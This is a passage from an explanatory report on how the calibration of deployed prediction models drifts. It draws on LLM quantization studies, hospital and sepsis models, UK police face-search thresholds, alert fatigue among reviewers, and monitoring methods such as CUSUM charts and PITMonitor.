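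*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how often hosted models change. It reports hourly checks of 189 model endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) from 10 providers over more than four months, using the probabilities of single tokens. The nine providers with published rates had 37 likely changes in about 43 endpoint-years, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The method doesn't measure whether calibration got worse, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

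*Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one that customers receive, which makes those documents harder for an auditor to rely on. If the software company in the example builds its checker on a hosted model, the accuracy it declares could be that of a model the office stopped using months ago.

A prompt change also requires a new calibration test, even if the change looks trivial. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave two small language models 1,200 multiple-choice questions with the answer options in eight orders. The smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the larger one on 55%.

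They also measured the effect of two ways to save computing resources. One is quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits. The other is running the model once per question instead of averaging its probabilities over four orders of the answer options.

| Model and setting | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 16 bits, four runs | 58% | 55% | 0.03 |
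| same, one run | 68% | 49% | 0.18 |
| same, one run, 4 bits | 68% | 35% | 0.33 |
| same, one run, 3 bits | 77% | 25% | 0.51 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 16 bits, four runs | 80% | 71% | 0.08 |
| same, one run | 91% | 67% | 0.24 |
| same, one run, 4 bits | 90% | 62% | 0.28 |

Going from four runs to one made both models less accurate and more confident. When a model gives different answers to different orders, averaging lowers its confidence, but the disagreement can't be seen in a single run. Compression to 4 bits cut accuracy and left average confidence almost unchanged. At 3 bits the smaller model was no better than chance, and its confidence was at its highest. Someone who watched only the average score in the log would have concluded that most of these changes improved the model or had no effect.

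Khan and colleagues tested tiny models and used the simplest compression method, so the damage to a large commercial model is probably smaller. Compressing their models to 6 bits did not lower accuracy and hardly affected calibration. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers five larger models. Their accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points, little enough for all five to pass an ordinary accuracy check.

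*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found only minor changes in average confidence for most models and tasks. This is limited reassurance, because stable confidence was the problem in Khan and colleagues' results. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that 4-bit compression increased calibration error and had the strongest effect where the original model was already unsure. In a system that sends unsure cases to a person, a small change in the score is most likely to affect how those cases are handled.

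Compressing a model can improve its calibration or make it worse. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) studied models that process images together with text. Compression often improved calibration in models trained on carefully selected data, but compressing the part that handles text raised calibration error by 98%. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) compared ways to choose the example texts that guide compression, across eight models and nine benchmarks. The best choice depended on which behaviour of the scores the user wanted to preserve. An office can't predict from these results how compression will change its own scores, so it would have to test the compressed version.

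Drawing fewer samples per case to save computing time can change agreement scores even when the model stays the same. If each sample has an 80% chance of giving the model's usual answer, that answer reaches a threshold of 0.70 in 88% of cases with ten samples. With three samples, it does so in only 51% of cases, because all three must match (two out of three is only 0.67). As a result, far more cases go to a human unnecessarily.

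A threshold chosen under one setting may also fail under another. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested this for conformal prediction, in which a system returns a set of possible answers. The threshold is chosen on labelled cases so that the set contains the right answer at a target rate, such as 90%. The thresholds worked when the model ran with the settings used to choose them. In the worst mismatch between settings, the sets contained the right answer less often than the target for all eight models on all four datasets.

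Fallback models deserve particular suspicion because some systems, when demand peaks, pass cases to a second, cheaper model and apply the same threshold to its scores. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows how much the right threshold can differ between models. Three small models answered school science questions under a rule meant to keep errors below 10% of the questions they answered. Under this rule, Qwen could answer 85% of the questions, Llama 70% and Gemma 29%. Gemma was only somewhat less accurate than Qwen, getting 78% of all questions right compared with 87%, but it spread its probability more widely over the options, even on questions it answered correctly.

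A monthly average can hide errors from a fallback model. If the fallback model handles 5% of the applications and its scores are wrong by 0.10, it adds at most 0.005 to the overall calibration error. Those applications might all have arrived in the two days before a deadline, which is another reason to log the model version with each one.

### Two decades of drift in hospital models

The best long-term evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the outcome for every patient. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from the 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. All the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but they overestimated the risk. The overestimation grew over time in the regression models and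 stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network models.

Van Calster and colleagues (2023) report that AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. With the formula from the sepsis example, that fall alone would make a score of 0.30 correspond to a true risk of about 25%. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also reports that calibration worsened while ranking held steady in models of death within 30 days of admission.

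Scores and outcomes can move in opposite directions. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, gave British and Irish patients an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, and 4.1% died. In 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Surgeons may have become willing to operate on sicker patients because surgery and aftercare had improved. The average prediction would then rise even though patients with the same inputs had become less likely to die. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

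The problem persists in more recent data. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on veterans' operations from 2013 and followed them until 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all. Accuracy and calibration got worse in all three models.

The readmission model caught a growing share of readmissions over the years, which made it appear to improve even as its accuracy and calibration deteriorated. The readmission rate was falling, so the model was probably overestimating risk more and more, which would put additional patients above the threshold.

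Davis and colleagues also kept a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever a statistical test detected worse calibration. They did this twice for the mortality model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. Four of the twelve recalibrations came in 2020, when the pandemic began. The intervals were irregular, so a yearly schedule would have been too slow in some years and unnecessary in others.

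Drift also affected men and women differently. The original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the calibration gap between them narrowed. A fairness report that showed only this gap would have suggested progress, although the accuracy gap between them grew over the same period.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a hospital software supplier, released a model that gives patients a sepsis score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, far below the developer's figure, and calibration was poor. At a score threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. These counts imply that 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, compared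 with 7% of all stays.

The poor result doesn't show that the model had drifted, because it may never have worked well in Michigan. The researchers and the developer also defined sepsis differently, and a score can be accurate under one definition but not the other. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the researchers used official diagnostic criteria, while the developer's definition relied on treatment.

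The pandemic then caused a sudden change in the patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
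| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains why a higher share of patients had alerts, but removing healthier patients can't by itself increase the total number. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

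Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the alerts were right, so their figures don't show whether the scores had lost calibration. The rise in alerts was a good reason to investigate, but many of the additional alerts may have pointed to patients who really were in danger. Scores can also become seriously wrong without any change in the number of alerts, as in the office example, where it stays at 500.

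Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each one, they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

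| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Alert precision at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But even after local tuning, a score of 30 means something different at each site. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but alerts there were less precise than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

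The 2026 study covers the period right after each system installed the new version, so it compares places but can't show how the scores will perform over the years. Organisations are also replacing the first version slowly. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it, while 95 used the second.

Some alerts in the study could have helped to produce the outcome labels that made them look correct. A patient counted as a sepsis case only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which suggests that the effect was small.

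## How workload and targets degrade alerts and the record of them

A log can also become misleading while the model, the applications and the rules stay the same. If the office has too few reviewers, or a manager sets them a target, people move the threshold, or keep it and stop reading every alert. After either change, the figures in the log no longer mean what they did before.

### Moving the threshold to fit the staff

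The office's cost-based threshold of 0.25 produces 500 alerts a month, which take 125 hours to review. Suppose some reviewers leave and the rest have time to review only 200 a month. The manager raises the threshold to 0.50, so the 300 applications with a score of 0.30 now go through without review.

| Figure | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 500 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 225 | 135 |
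| Alert precision | 45% | 67.5% |
| Alerts closed without correction | 275 | 65 |
| Missed cases | 205 | 295 |
| Share of errors caught | 52% | 31% |

If a monthly report showed precision without the threshold, it would look as if the system or its reviewers had improved. The office can also see that fewer errors were caught, but a manager could easily think applicants were making fewer mistakes. The damage is visible only in the last two rows, which the office can't fill in from its alerts.

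With a fixed quota, the threshold changes with the number of applications, even if no one decides to change it. Suppose the software always selects the 200 highest scores, and 20,000 applications arrive in the month of a deadline, with the usual mix of scores. The quota covers all 100 applications with a score of 0.90 and 100 of the 300 with a score of 0.60. Reviewers catch 150 errors, and 710 go undetected. Precision rises to 75%, the highest of any month, while the share of errors caught drops to 17%. Some systems also switch to a cheaper model at peak load, which makes comparisons with other months even less reliable.

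### The British police face searches

In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised the similarity threshold of a face-search tool to reduce bias, then reversed the decision a month later because the higher threshold produced too few results. The tool is part of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody. Officers submit an image of a face from CCTV or a phone, and the tool returns the photographs whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

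The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes its test of the software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs. Some searches were for people who were not in the database, so any result from those searches showed the wrong person. The other searches were for people who were in it.

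| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned, all searches | Stranger returned, Black women | Stranger returned, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At 0.80, searches for Black women returned a stranger about 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.90 that difference disappeared, but there was a smaller one in how often the software found people who were in the database: it found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

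The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Jones, 2026). In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey made public what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which reported on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce it significantly. The share of searches with at least one possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the order the following month.

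At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches a month with a possible match. The reported figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 in 100 true matches, which suggests that most of the lost results showed strangers. The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so it contains many more strangers who could score high. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly good. A true match from a blurred CCTV image may score much lower, and the higher threshold could have removed many such matches.

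Following up a few hundred of the lost matches could have helped settle the question. The forces instead based their complaint on the number of leads, which tends to rise when the threshold is lowered because it includes strangers as well as culprits.

In its documents, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but also describes a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias, and that trained officers carefully review results before anyone acts on them. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The number of people the police questioned after a false match is not known.

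The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold is in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if the database contains that person. The laboratory's table suggests that this means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The summary lists reissued training and guidance and the replacement algorithm as responses to the test, but leaves out the month with the higher threshold.

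The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed to have heard about the bias only the week before. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, writing as police and crime commissioners in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, also expressed concern about the bias and the safeguards.

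Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports that the regulator has since been examining the bias. The regulator has also audited five forces' use of facial recognition. The forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

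The government also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected people. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a seller of face-recognition software, summarises the results, published in November 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That may not be the same measure as the earlier 56%, so it doesn't show that the threshold has fallen further. The inspectors found that officers sometimes relied on possible matches without enough checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. Both findings weaken the Home Office's argument that human review protects people from the bias.

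The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on 4 November 2026, promises a law on police use of these technologies and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

### How reviewers respond to more alerts

If an office is short of staff but keeps the same alert threshold, each reviewer gets more alerts. The most detailed figures on what happens next come from medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013 (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The clinicians' software showed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

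Clinicians who received more reminders per patient visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30% lower for each additional reminder. If that effect were causal and held at every level, the number of accepted reminders would be proportional to n · 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of reminders per visit. This product peaks at about three reminders, close to the median clinician's 3.2, so a fourth reminder would reduce the total number accepted.

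About a quarter of reminders repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference, so a busy clinic alone doesn't explain the refusals.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert over time. Of the six new reminders they followed, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But they cite an earlier experiment in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

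These results come from comparing different clinicians, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. A low acceptance rate isn't necessarily bad, since many refusals of such alerts are justified, and nobody checked which of these were. The alerts came from fixed rules rather than an AI model, but there is no obvious reason people would be more patient with alerts from a model.

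More recent hospital research supports this. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. Some nurses ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, also from 2026, hospital staff told interviewers that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Some felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. An office that waits for reviewers to complain may therefore hear nothing once they have stopped relying on the alerts.

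Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching as one explanation, in which people act on a signal about as often as it proves right. Suppose the office's reviewers did this and chose which alerts to take seriously without looking at the score. With 500 alerts at 45% precision, they would catch 45% of the 225 errors, or about 101. With 200 alerts at 67.5%, they would catch 67.5% of 135, or about 91. Raising the threshold would then make the office miss only about 10 more errors a month, instead of 90. Real reviewers surely do better than chance at picking alerts, but the calculation shows why a longer list of alerts can help little.

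People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to give up the search sooner.

In the office, 45% of alerts are justified, so rarity shouldn't affect the alert queue much. It matters more for the check sample, because at a threshold of 0.50 only 3% of the applications that pass without review contain an error. If reviewers overlook 30% of the errors in a random sample of those applications, the office will estimate about 207 missed cases instead of 295. Reviewing a form isn't the same as scanning an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different. But overlooked errors make the system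 look better than it is, and a larger sample would not correct this.

### Unread alerts as outcome labels

A reviewer's decision closes the alert and usually also becomes the outcome label. Suppose 45% of 500 alerts are justified, but the reviewers can read only half of them and confirm the other 250 without opening them. The log then contains about 112 confirmations from alerts that were read and 250 from alerts that were not, so recorded precision is about 72% instead of 45%.

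The general formula is

recorded precision = u · k + (1 − u) · true precision

where u is the share of alerts that nobody reads and k is the share of those that reviewers confirm. If they close all unread alerts as false instead, recorded precision falls to 22.5%. The direction may simply depend on which button takes less effort. A form that demands a written reason for overruling the system, but none for agreeing with it, pushes reviewers towards confirmation.

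Alert labels can be unreliable even when the recorded precision is plausible. If 45% of the unread alerts were correct and reviewers confirmed a random 45% of them, recorded precision would be exactly right, but about half of the labels on those alerts would be wrong.

Unread confirmations also harm people. About 138 of the 250 applications in the example are correct, but the office treats them as faulty. Suppose it returns the applications, each wrongly returned one causes 100 euros of harm, and applicants with a real error correct it themselves. The office still avoids 18,000 euros of harm from the 225 real errors. But the wrongly returned applications cause 13,750 euros of harm and the reviews that took place cost 5,000 euros, so the month ends with a loss of 750 euros. A calculation from the log would subtract 20 euros for each of the 500 recorded reviews and add 80 euros for each confirmed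 error, giving a gain of 19,000 euros for the same month.

The log entry for application 20418 records the times of the alert and its closure, 33 minutes apart, but not when a reviewer opened the alert. If it also recorded the opening time, someone could find the alerts that reviewers closed within seconds. Checking whether the slower decisions were right would still require a second, blind review.

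### How spoiled labels return as scores

The damage spreads when the office uses these labels to recalibrate its scores. Suppose again that reviewers read half of the alerts in each score group. The recorded error rates, and therefore the new scores, depend on what they do with the rest:

| True error rate | New score if they confirm unread alerts | New score if they close unread alerts as false |
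|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.45 |

In the first case, an application with a 30% chance of an error gets a score of 0.65. If the office raised its threshold to 0.50 to save work, it would still get all 500 alerts. A calibration test on the next month's alerts would show nothing wrong as long as the reviewers kept confirming half of them without reading them, because the scores and the labels would contain the same mistake.

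The second case is worse because it is harder to notice. At their new score of 0.15, the 300 applications in the first row fall below the threshold of 0.25 and stop raising alerts. The reviewers now have time to read all 200 remaining monthly alerts, so their labels become accurate again, and the next recalibration restores the scores of the other two groups to 0.60 and 0.90. But nobody reviews the 300 applications, so their score stays at 0.15.

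The office ends up with 200 alerts, a precision of 67.5% and 295 missed cases, the same as if the manager had raised the threshold to 0.50. But nobody decided to raise it, and the threshold recorded in the log is still 0.25. A check sample would not expose the problem quickly. Among 500 randomly chosen applications that raised no alert, about 41 would have a score of 0.15. Those 41 would contain eight or nine errors, compared with the six expected from the score, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

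Retraining can pass on more of the reviewers' habits, because a model learns whatever patterns the labels contain. If reviewers close alerts unread mainly on the last day of the month, and self-employed people tend to apply then, the new model will learn to predict few mistakes for self-employed applicants. If the training data label every unreviewed application as correct, the 205 errors missed at a threshold of 0.25 become examples of correct forms.

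Repeated alerts make such labels look more reliable than they are. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians dismissed 88% of repeat reminders for the same patient if they had dismissed the first one, and 52% if they had accepted it. A second label on the same case may therefore mostly repeat the first decision, and training a model on both would count one judgment twice.

Some systems use people's responses this way on purpose. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists proposed remedies for alert fatigue, including a model that learns how each prescriber responds and suppresses alerts accordingly. Single-site studies have found this feasible. It would reduce interruptions, but if a doctor dismissed warnings without reading them, the model would learn to stop showing them, including the few that matter.

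### Indicators that become targets

Time pressure is one reason to click through alerts, and a performance target is another. Economists speak of Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes less reliable as evidence once people use it as a target. In the office, there is an easy way to meet almost any target drawn from the log:

| Target | Easy way to meet it | Side effect each month |
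|---|---|---|
| Alert precision of at least 65% | raise the threshold to 0.50 | 90 more missed cases |
| No more than 30% of alerts closed without correction | confirm half of the alerts unread | about 138 correct applications treated as faulty |
| At least 300 errors found | lower the threshold to 0.15 | 500 more reviews, which cost 4,000 euros more than they save |
| At least 65% of all errors caught | overlook half of the errors in the check sample | recorded share rises from 52% to 69% with no extra error caught |

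All of this can happen when everyone is honest. A manager may sincerely believe that 67.5% precision is better than 45%, and a tired reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a sampled application has no reason to look again. The last target is still the best of the four because it counts missed cases, but it needs people with no stake in the result to review the check sample.

The police case resembles the third row. Forces judged the tool by how many searches produced a lead, and lowering the threshold was the quickest way to increase that number.

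### When fitting the threshold to capacity is defensible

Someone has to decide what to do when there is more work than staff, and raising the threshold is often the right answer. It puts the remaining reviews where errors are most likely. If the office kept the threshold at 0.25 and reviewed the alerts in order of arrival until time ran out, it would open 200 of the 500 and catch about 90 errors instead of 135. A higher threshold also beats pretending to review everything, because the labels stay accurate. For the defence to hold, the office has to write down what it decided and what it expects to lose:

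| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Period | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Reason | staff for 200 reviews a month instead of 500 |
| Expected missed cases | 295 a month instead of 205 |
| Expected extra harm | 7,200 euros a month to the office, 27,000 to applicants |
| Saving | 6,000 euros a month in reviews |
| Approved by | head of the benefits department |

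Whether the decision is justified depends on the entry on harm. If the office counts only its own costs, it loses 1,200 euros a month, which it may well accept during a staff shortage. If each uncorrected error also costs the applicant 300 euros, as assumed earlier, the combined loss is 28,200 euros a month to save 75 hours of work. The office should then look for another reviewer, as the lack of staff is a weak justification for a loss of that size.

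The office calculates the expected number of missed cases, 295, by adding up the scores of all applications below the threshold. This works only if the scores are calibrated. In the month when the odds of an error doubled, the sum would still have been 295, but the real number would have been about 522. The office therefore has to keep checking the calibration, even when it has the least time to do it. The check sample takes up the same reviewers' time and leads to few corrections, so it is an obvious thing to cut.

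The office would miss fewer errors with a small sample aimed at the affected group. It could use 40 of its 200 reviews for a random selection of the 300 applications that no longer raise alerts. It would expect to find 12 errors there and miss about 24 in the alerts it skips, so it would catch about 12 fewer errors a month overall. The sample would also help show who bears the loss, which in the earlier example fell disproportionately on second-language applicants.

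The end date matters too, because without it later months will be judged against the higher precision. When the office returns to a threshold of 0.25, precision will fall back to 45%, and a manager without the record might mistake the drop for a fault.

With live face recognition, a related technology that scans passers-by, police have shown that thresholds can be made public. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) explains to the public that raising the threshold means fewer people are wrongly identified but also fewer are found. The official table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists the threshold and number of alerts for each deployment. At Holyhead, the system detected 2,038 faces over three days at a threshold of 0.64 and raised no alerts. These figures don't show whether the system missed anyone, but readers can compare them with another deployment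 at the same threshold.

The reversal of the database threshold doesn't meet that standard. The police chiefs documented their reason, and they may have been right if most of the lost matches were true ones. But the 56% and 14% figures can't show whether they were, and the data protection regulator didn't learn of the bias until more than a year after the decision.

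## Detecting lost calibration and correcting the scores

Suppose the office compares its scores with new outcome labels every day and raises an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the office can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of a year without a false alarm is less than 1 in 100 million.

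Repeatedly testing a rolling window, such as the latest 30 days, can still raise many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this for systems in which a language model grades another system's output. A rolling test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and on 67% in another. An anytime-valid test, whose false-alarm limit holds however often someone looks at the results, raised one on about 3%.

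If the office used a much stricter level for each day, such as 0.05/365, a small change might never produce enough evidence on any single day, even if it lasted for months. The two methods below add up the evidence from case to case.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

CUSUM (cumulative sum) charts come from industrial quality control, where they have been in use since the 1950s. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt them to confidence scores. The office first decides which change it wants to detect, for example a doubling of the odds of an error. For each fully reviewed application with score p, the chart then calculates

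W = ln(2 / (1 + p)) if the application contains an error
W = ln(1 / (1 + p)) if it does not

and adds it to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

W is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of this outcome if the odds have doubled, divided by its probability if the scores are still right. Five reviewed applications might give this:

| Score | Error found? | W | Sum |
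|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | yes | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | no | −0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | no | −0.47 | 0 |
| 0.01 | yes | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | no | −0.05 | 0.63 |

Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would push the sum far down and delay the next alarm.

The alarm limit comes from simulation. A computer draws 5,000 sets of outcomes as if the scores were calibrated, calculates the sum for each, and places the limit at the value that only a small share α of the sums exceed. It repeats this at every step because the limit depends on the scores received so far.

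Franck and colleagues simulated the chart with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α = 0.005. When the odds had doubled, the chart signalled after 37 cases on average. With calibrated scores, it raised a false alarm after 234 cases on average. An office with 500 alerts a month would therefore get about two false alarms a month, so α should be much smaller in practice.

They used α = 0.00001 in a test with a model that distinguished vehicles from animals in photographs. They left birds and planes out of its training data, then introduced them at the 3,501st image of the test. The chart signalled at the 3,533rd. Half of the images after the change showed birds or planes, so a new type of case that appears only occasionally would take longer to detect.

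The chart needs only scores and outcomes, not access to the model, but someone has to guess the direction of the change. In the photograph test, a chart set for halved odds missed the change entirely. More general versions replace p with

g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ multiplies the odds and γ changes how extreme the scores are. An office that doesn't know what to expect can run four charts, with δ and γ each set above and below 1, and accept more false alarms. A monitor that watches only the calibration slope, like the one for loan-risk models in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), ignores changes in the overall level by design. It would miss the office's doubled odds, which left the slope at 1.

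The office could have detected the doubled odds from its alerts alone. Alert precision rose from 45% to 60% that month, but the average score of the alerts stayed at 0.45. After one week, reviewers would have found about 75 errors in 125 alerts, compared with the 56 expected from the scores. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. A report on alert precision should therefore always include the average score of the same alerts.

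Reviewing one alert also provides about as much evidence as reviewing seven applications without alerts, because after the odds double, the average alert adds 0.051 to the sum and the average application without an alert adds 0.007. But if applicants start to make a new kind of mistake that the model scores at 0.01, reviewing only the alerts won't reveal it.

### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5%, however long it runs. It is named after the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the model gave to an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If a model gave a 30% chance to a waiting time of 12 days or less, and the wait was 12 days, the PIT is 0.30. PIT values keep the same distribution as long as the model's calibration stays the same.

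The monitor ranks each new value among all t values so far and calculates

p_t = (R_t − 1 + V_t) / t

where R_t is the rank and V_t is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and p_t is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The monitor then bets that new values of p_t will land where earlier ones did. It divides the scale into 100 bins, starts each with a count of one, and calculates the payoff e_t as 100 times the share of earlier counts in the bin where p_t lands. The stake doubles if that bin holds 2% of the counts and halves if it holds 0.5%. As long as nothing changes, the bets are fair and the average payoff is 1. After a change, the values cluster in certain bins and the average payoff rises above 1.

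Since nobody knows when a change will begin, the monitor adds a small new stake at every case:

M_t = e_t · (M_(t−1) + 1 / (t(t + 1)))

The added stakes total 1. The monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. The guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, which implies that a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

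Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The best of the older methods was ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of a window:

| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with a false alarm before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Average delay, sudden change | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Average delay, gradual change | 189 cases | 27 cases |
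| Average delay, change that starts in part of the inputs and spreads | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

The older method, ADWIN, did better on every measure. PITMonitor's advantage is its guarantee on false alarms, whereas ADWIN's false-alarm rate can keep growing on a longer stream. Four of the other six methods raised false alarms on more than 90% of the streams, though Farran ran them all with default settings. At 500 reviewed cases a month, a delay of 1,919 cases is nearly four months.

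The test used a model that predicts a quantity. A yes-or-no outcome needs an extra random step to produce suitable PIT values, and Farran does not report how quickly the monitor would react in that case. The monitor also reacts more slowly after a long stable period, because its bets still reflect the old pattern.

PITMonitor detects changes in calibration, not poor calibration. The office's raw scores were too high from the first day. The monitor would raise no alarm as long as they remained equally wrong, but it would raise one if they improved.

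The guarantee also assumes independent cases from an unchanging source, which is doubtful in an office with deadlines and tax advisers who submit 40 forms at once. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tried related detectors on real forecast data, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The system's automatic response to its alarms caused the damage. Before relying on such a monitor, the office should run it on a period it knows to be stable and count the alarms.

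### Late labels and the size of the sample

Both methods have to wait for outcome labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years for medical predictions.

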